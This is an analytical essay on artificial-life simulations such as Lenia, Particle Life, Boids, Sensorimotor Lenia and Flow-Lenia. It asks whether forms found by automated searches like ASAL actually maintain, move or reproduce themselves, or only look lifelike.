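The Lenia cells are the strongest candidates for autopoiesis among the forms that ASAL found. A Lenia blob survives only by recreating the density it needs, so one that lasted would meet the closure condition much as a glider does. But Kumar and colleagues ran their Lenia patterns for only 256 steps and report no tests of whether the patterns recover from damage.

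Even a form's persistence can depend on the simulation's time step. *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (Davis, 2024) describes a glider that lasts for 100 updates when each update advances time by 0.2, but disappears earlier when the step is 0.17 or 0.26. Davis mapped the glider's survival across many step sizes and grid resolutions, counting it as stable while its total mass stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times the starting value. The border between settings where it survives and those where it fails looks like a fractal, with more detail at every magnification he tried.

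A coarse time step can destroy a pattern by making the simulation less accurate. More surprisingly, a finer step can also destroy the glider, which means that it isn't an approximation of an ideal glider in continuous time. Other researchers had suspected that this happens only because standard Lenia clips cell values. Davis's version needs no clipping, since each cell moves part of the way towards a target value, but the glider still fails at the finer step.

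One can reasonably treat the step size as part of the simulated world's physics, as it is in the Game of Life. A form that exists at only one step size can still be a genuine individual in that world. But a claim that a Lenia rule supports a certain creature should include the step size, and trying a few nearby values would show how fragile the creature is.

Boids and Particle Life cannot meet the closure condition at the level of their basic parts, because their rules never create new agents or particles, or change a particle's type. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (Battle, 2024) builds on an earlier automaton that Varela described. It presents particles that move much as those in Particle Life do, but also transform when they collide. A structure can therefore include the reactions that make its own parts, whereas the Particle Life caterpillar can only collect parts that already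 exist.

Both forms could still persist in a weaker sense. A flock can last while individual agents join and leave, and a caterpillar could replace lost particles with others of the same type. To test whether the caterpillar repairs itself, a researcher could move one segment's particles to a distant part of the plane and see whether the body closes the gap or falls apart. The same test would work for a flock. Kumar and colleagues report neither test, so their evidence doesn't show whether either form maintains itself.

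### Self-produced movement

A Lenia pattern moves by continually growing at the front and dying at the back, so if it travels steadily and keeps its shape, that is also some evidence that it maintains itself.

Boids agents are a much weaker case because the program makes every agent move at a fixed speed, so they would keep moving even if each ignored all the others. The group can produce its own coordination, such as circling or following in a line, and ASAL's searches do find coordinated groups. But a shared direction may only show that the agents respond to their neighbours, which the neural network allows by design.

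The caterpillar could be a better example of self-produced movement. Attractions in Particle Life need not be mutual, so one cluster can chase another across the plane without an outside push, and a body containing such pairs might crawl. But Kumar and colleagues scored only still pictures of the caterpillar and don't report whether it travels.

### Reproduction, inheritance and evolution

In Boids and Particle Life, a group can divide even though the number of agents or particles is fixed. A flock of 128 Boids agents could split into two flocks of 64, and each of these could split again, but after seven rounds of halving only single agents would be left. Particle Life has a similar limit. In Lenia, a growing pattern creates new mass, so only the size of the grid limits division.

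Inheritance is harder to establish than division. Every agent in a Boids simulation uses the same neural network, and every cell in a Lenia grid follows the same rule. If a blob divides and both halves look like the original, this may be because the rule produces such blobs from almost any starting material. Similarly, a candle flame gets its colour from its fuel, not from the flame that lit it.

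Inheritance is still possible under a shared rule. Some Lenia rules support several stable forms, so a parent might produce offspring of its own form. A Particle Life cluster with an unusual share of green particles might pass on a similar mixture when it splits, and a flock that circles clockwise might divide into two clockwise flocks. One could test this by changing one parent but not another, under the same rule, and checking whether their offspring differ in the same way. Kumar and colleagues report no such test, even for the "one cell" then "two cells" sequence they describe as self-replication.

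Evolution also requires inherited differences that affect reproduction over many generations. ASAL uses mutation and selection, but the search program applies them between simulations. Its genetic algorithm copies a Lenia pattern's parameters because the pattern's image is unusual, not because the pattern has produced offspring.

### Sensorimotor Lenia

Hamon and colleagues searched Lenia for forms that keep moving and survive collisions. They call such a form a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual, and behaves usefully in its environment. Their system, Sensorimotor Lenia, has one channel in which a creature can develop and another that contains obstacles. Any creature mass that touches an obstacle disappears, so a creature can detect an obstacle only through damage to its own body.

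The search varies 130 numbers in the rule and a starting block of 40 by 40 cells, and goes as follows:

1. The program tries 40 random settings and records where the centre of mass ends up after 50 steps.
2. It picks a goal position, usually somewhat farther away than earlier patterns have reached.
3. It takes the stored setting that came closest to the goal without collapsing or spreading too far. In four rounds out of five, it also mutates this setting.
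4. It uses gradient descent to make the state after 50 steps look more like a small disc at the goal, with obstacles scattered at random over half of the grid.
5. It tests the new setting with 20 arrangements of obstacles, stores the average end position, and returns to step 2. One search has 120 rounds.

Hamon and colleagues' search scores only the last step, as ASAL's search for a single prompt does. They test how patterns behave over time separately, after the search. Each pattern runs for 2,000 steps, 40 times as long as in the search, and must remain a single connected body without dying out or taking over the grid. It must also travel at least 100 grid cells from its starting point. A pattern that does both then goes through 50 more runs, each with 24 obstacles, one of which lies in its path. It counts as a sensorimotor agent if it survives at least 95% of these runs.

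This survival rate is a practical version of what Beer calls a "cognitive domain", the share of all possible disturbances that an individual can survive. Nobody can list every possible disturbance in Lenia, so the researchers test a sample.

They compared ten searches with random settings, using the same number of simulations for each method.

| Result | Goal-directed search | Random settings |
|---|---|---|
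| Simulations run | about 117,000 | about 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Of these, patterns that survive obstacles | 261 | 20 |

The goal-directed search was clearly much better than random search at finding moving patterns, and its patterns moved faster among obstacles. Its moving patterns were no more likely to pass the obstacle test (54% passed, compared with 67% for random search), although 30 random patterns are too few for a precise comparison. Slow patterns may also pass more easily because they run into fewer obstacles. Many moving patterns that people had found by hand in earlier Lenia research died when they hit an obstacle.

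Hamon and colleagues gave the ten best agents 45 further tests that they hadn't faced during the search. The agents nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles, and they kept their shape when cells updated at random times instead of all together. Fast-moving obstacles were more dangerous. When the researchers erased part of one pattern, it rebuilt its body and changed direction. This is direct evidence of repair, and it shows how damage from an obstacle can steer a creature that has no separate sense organs.

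Some collisions between two creatures produced a third that could also navigate among obstacles. Hamon and colleagues call this a form of "reproduction", and suspect that it happens when one creature is regrowing after hitting a wall and the other supplies extra mass. This is better evidence of reproduction than a picture of two blobs, because the new creature also behaves like its parents. But all three follow the same rule, which also turns other starting shapes into similar creatures, so the resemblance doesn't show inheritance.

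The tests can also misclassify patterns. A pattern that replicated by splitting into two bodies would fail the single-body requirement. The movement test excludes anything that stays in one place, as a plant does, or circles in a small area. The survival test measures mass and connectedness, so a creature could hit an obstacle, turn into quite a different blob and still pass. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are specific to this system.

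### Searching Flow-Lenia for ecosystems

In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) searched for whole ecosystems instead of single creatures. They used Flow-Lenia, the version of Lenia that conserves mass. Each bit of matter carries some of the parameters that determine its behavior, and these parameters act like a genome. They travel with the matter, the program occasionally mutates them, and different genomes compete when streams of matter meet. This allows inheritance and selection within a single simulation, which isn't possible for the rule parameters in ASAL's Lenia.

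The search method is related to that of Hamon and colleagues, but its goals are values of seven measurements rather than positions on the grid. The measurements fall into three kinds.

Evolutionary activity measures how much genomes spread. Write p_i(t) for the share of all matter that carries genome i at measurement t. The program adds up the squares of all increases and ignores decreases:

$$EA = \sum_i\sum_t \max\left(0,\ p_i(t)-p_i(t-1)\right)^2$$

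A genome whose share of the matter rises from 10% to 30% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the measure. Squaring makes small fluctuations add very little, so the measure should mostly reflect genomes that spread substantially.

Compression measures complexity by the size of an MP4 video of the simulation. The file is small if the pattern is motionless and larger if it changes unpredictably.

The other five measurements describe how evenly matter is spread at the end, each at a different level of detail. The program divides the grid into blocks, finds the share of matter in each, and calculates the entropy of those shares. With four blocks, the entropy is 0 if one block holds everything and about 1.39 if each holds a quarter.

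Simulations ran for 10,000 steps on a 256-by-256 grid. To measure coverage, Michel and colleagues divided each of the seven measurements into five ranges, which gives 78,125 combinations. The search reached 576 of them and random sampling reached 205. The average distance between simulations was also higher for the search, at 0.874 compared with 0.476 for random sampling. The search therefore works as intended, but many of the combinations may be impossible, and reaching more of them doesn't in itself make a simulation more like an ecosystem.

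The researchers relied on videos to identify lifelike behavior. They saw large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones and clusters that resembled bacterial colonies. In a separate experiment with walls and narrow corridors, some large patterns broke into smaller, faster ones that could get through. In other runs, clusters of matter spread out and then developed different genomes, which reminded the researchers of species forming in separate places. It is easy to misread other behavior as feeding in a video, but one could check for feeding here by tracking whether the larger pattern's genome takes over the smaller one's matter.

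Each measurement can also be misleading. If two genomes keep swapping between 40% and 60% of the matter, every swap adds 0.04 to evolutionary activity, although nothing new evolves. A genome that takes over all the matter between two measurements adds 1, but a takeover measured in ten equal stages adds only 0.1 in total, so the result depends on how often the program measures. A genome can also spread through the grid like dye through water, without any bounded individual reproducing.

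Compressed video size can reward disorder because it keeps changing, which is the opposite weakness to that of a single image. Michel and colleagues found that their simulations often began chaotically, settled into large stable patterns, and became chaotic again. The stable patterns compressed best, so a search for the largest video would tend to avoid them. Entropy at any one level of detail stays the same when the blocks swap places, even if this cuts every creature in half. The researchers partly avoid these problems by looking for a spread of values instead of the highest ones. They report that the most interesting simulations tended to be balanced across several measurements.

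They then picked 40 varied simulations and reran each on grids of six sizes for seven lengths of time, 1,680 runs in all. On the largest grid, some runs produced coherent structures bigger than the original grid. But these may be temporary, because even 320,000 steps may not have been enough for the largest simulations to settle. The coarsest entropy measurements had also become nearly the same for every run, so they were useless for telling large ecosystems apart.

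### The argument from appearance

Kumar and colleagues call ASAL's discoveries "lifeforms", and it's tempting to take the name literally. They don't spell out an argument for doing so, but it would have to go something like this:

1. ASAL finds forms that look like living things.
2. Forms that look like living things are organised like living things.
3. Therefore, ASAL finds forms that are organised like living things.

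The first premise is true of at least some of the pictures. The second is false, as the wax apple shows. It usually holds for bacteria in pond water, because few other things there look like bacteria under a microscope and the pond's contents weren't chosen for their appearance. ASAL examines thousands of simulations and keeps those with the right look, so it can easily collect lookalikes. Appearance can mislead in nature too. In 1996, NASA scientists pointed to bacteria-like shapes in a Martian meteorite as possible fossils, but most researchers now think that ordinary chemistry can explain them.

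Appearance is much better evidence when it includes behaviour. If a video shows a Lenia cell repeatedly losing a piece and growing it back, the viewer has seen repair. Appearance is weak evidence in ASAL's case because a still picture shows so little of what the five criteria require.

Artificial life has largely depended on human observers, as defenders of ASAL could point out. Hamon and colleagues write that people have found most autopoietic structures in simulations by eye, through slow manual searches. But a person who finds a glider usually watches it move, and can then disturb it to see what happens. This history supports using appearance to find interesting forms, but not accepting it as proof of how they work.

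A better reply is that ASAL only needs to propose candidates for later tests. Michel and colleagues used their small simulations this way, to choose which ones to rerun on larger grids. Running each of ASAL's 8,192 Lenia patterns for 2,000 steps would take about 16 million steps, around 2% of what the search used. With suitable limits on mass and size, this would show which patterns last and which move. Some would probably pass, because Chan's pattern gave the search a head start. However, a search based on pictures may discard well-organised forms that look dull, and later tests cannot recover them.

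Defenders can also point out that tests of behaviour reflect their designers' ideas of life. In their preprint, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) describe their tests as measuring "what we consider in this paper as agency" and call some of the numerical limits arbitrary. A pattern fails if it covers too much of the grid or if its average mass changes too much from beginning to end, and someone else could reasonably set those limits differently.

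The objection is correct, but it also applies to CLIP, whose criteria for a living thing come from its unreleased training data. The criteria in a written test, unlike CLIP's, are open to dispute. Anyone who thinks a dividing creature should pass can remove the single-body requirement and rerun the test on the settings that Hamon and colleagues published.
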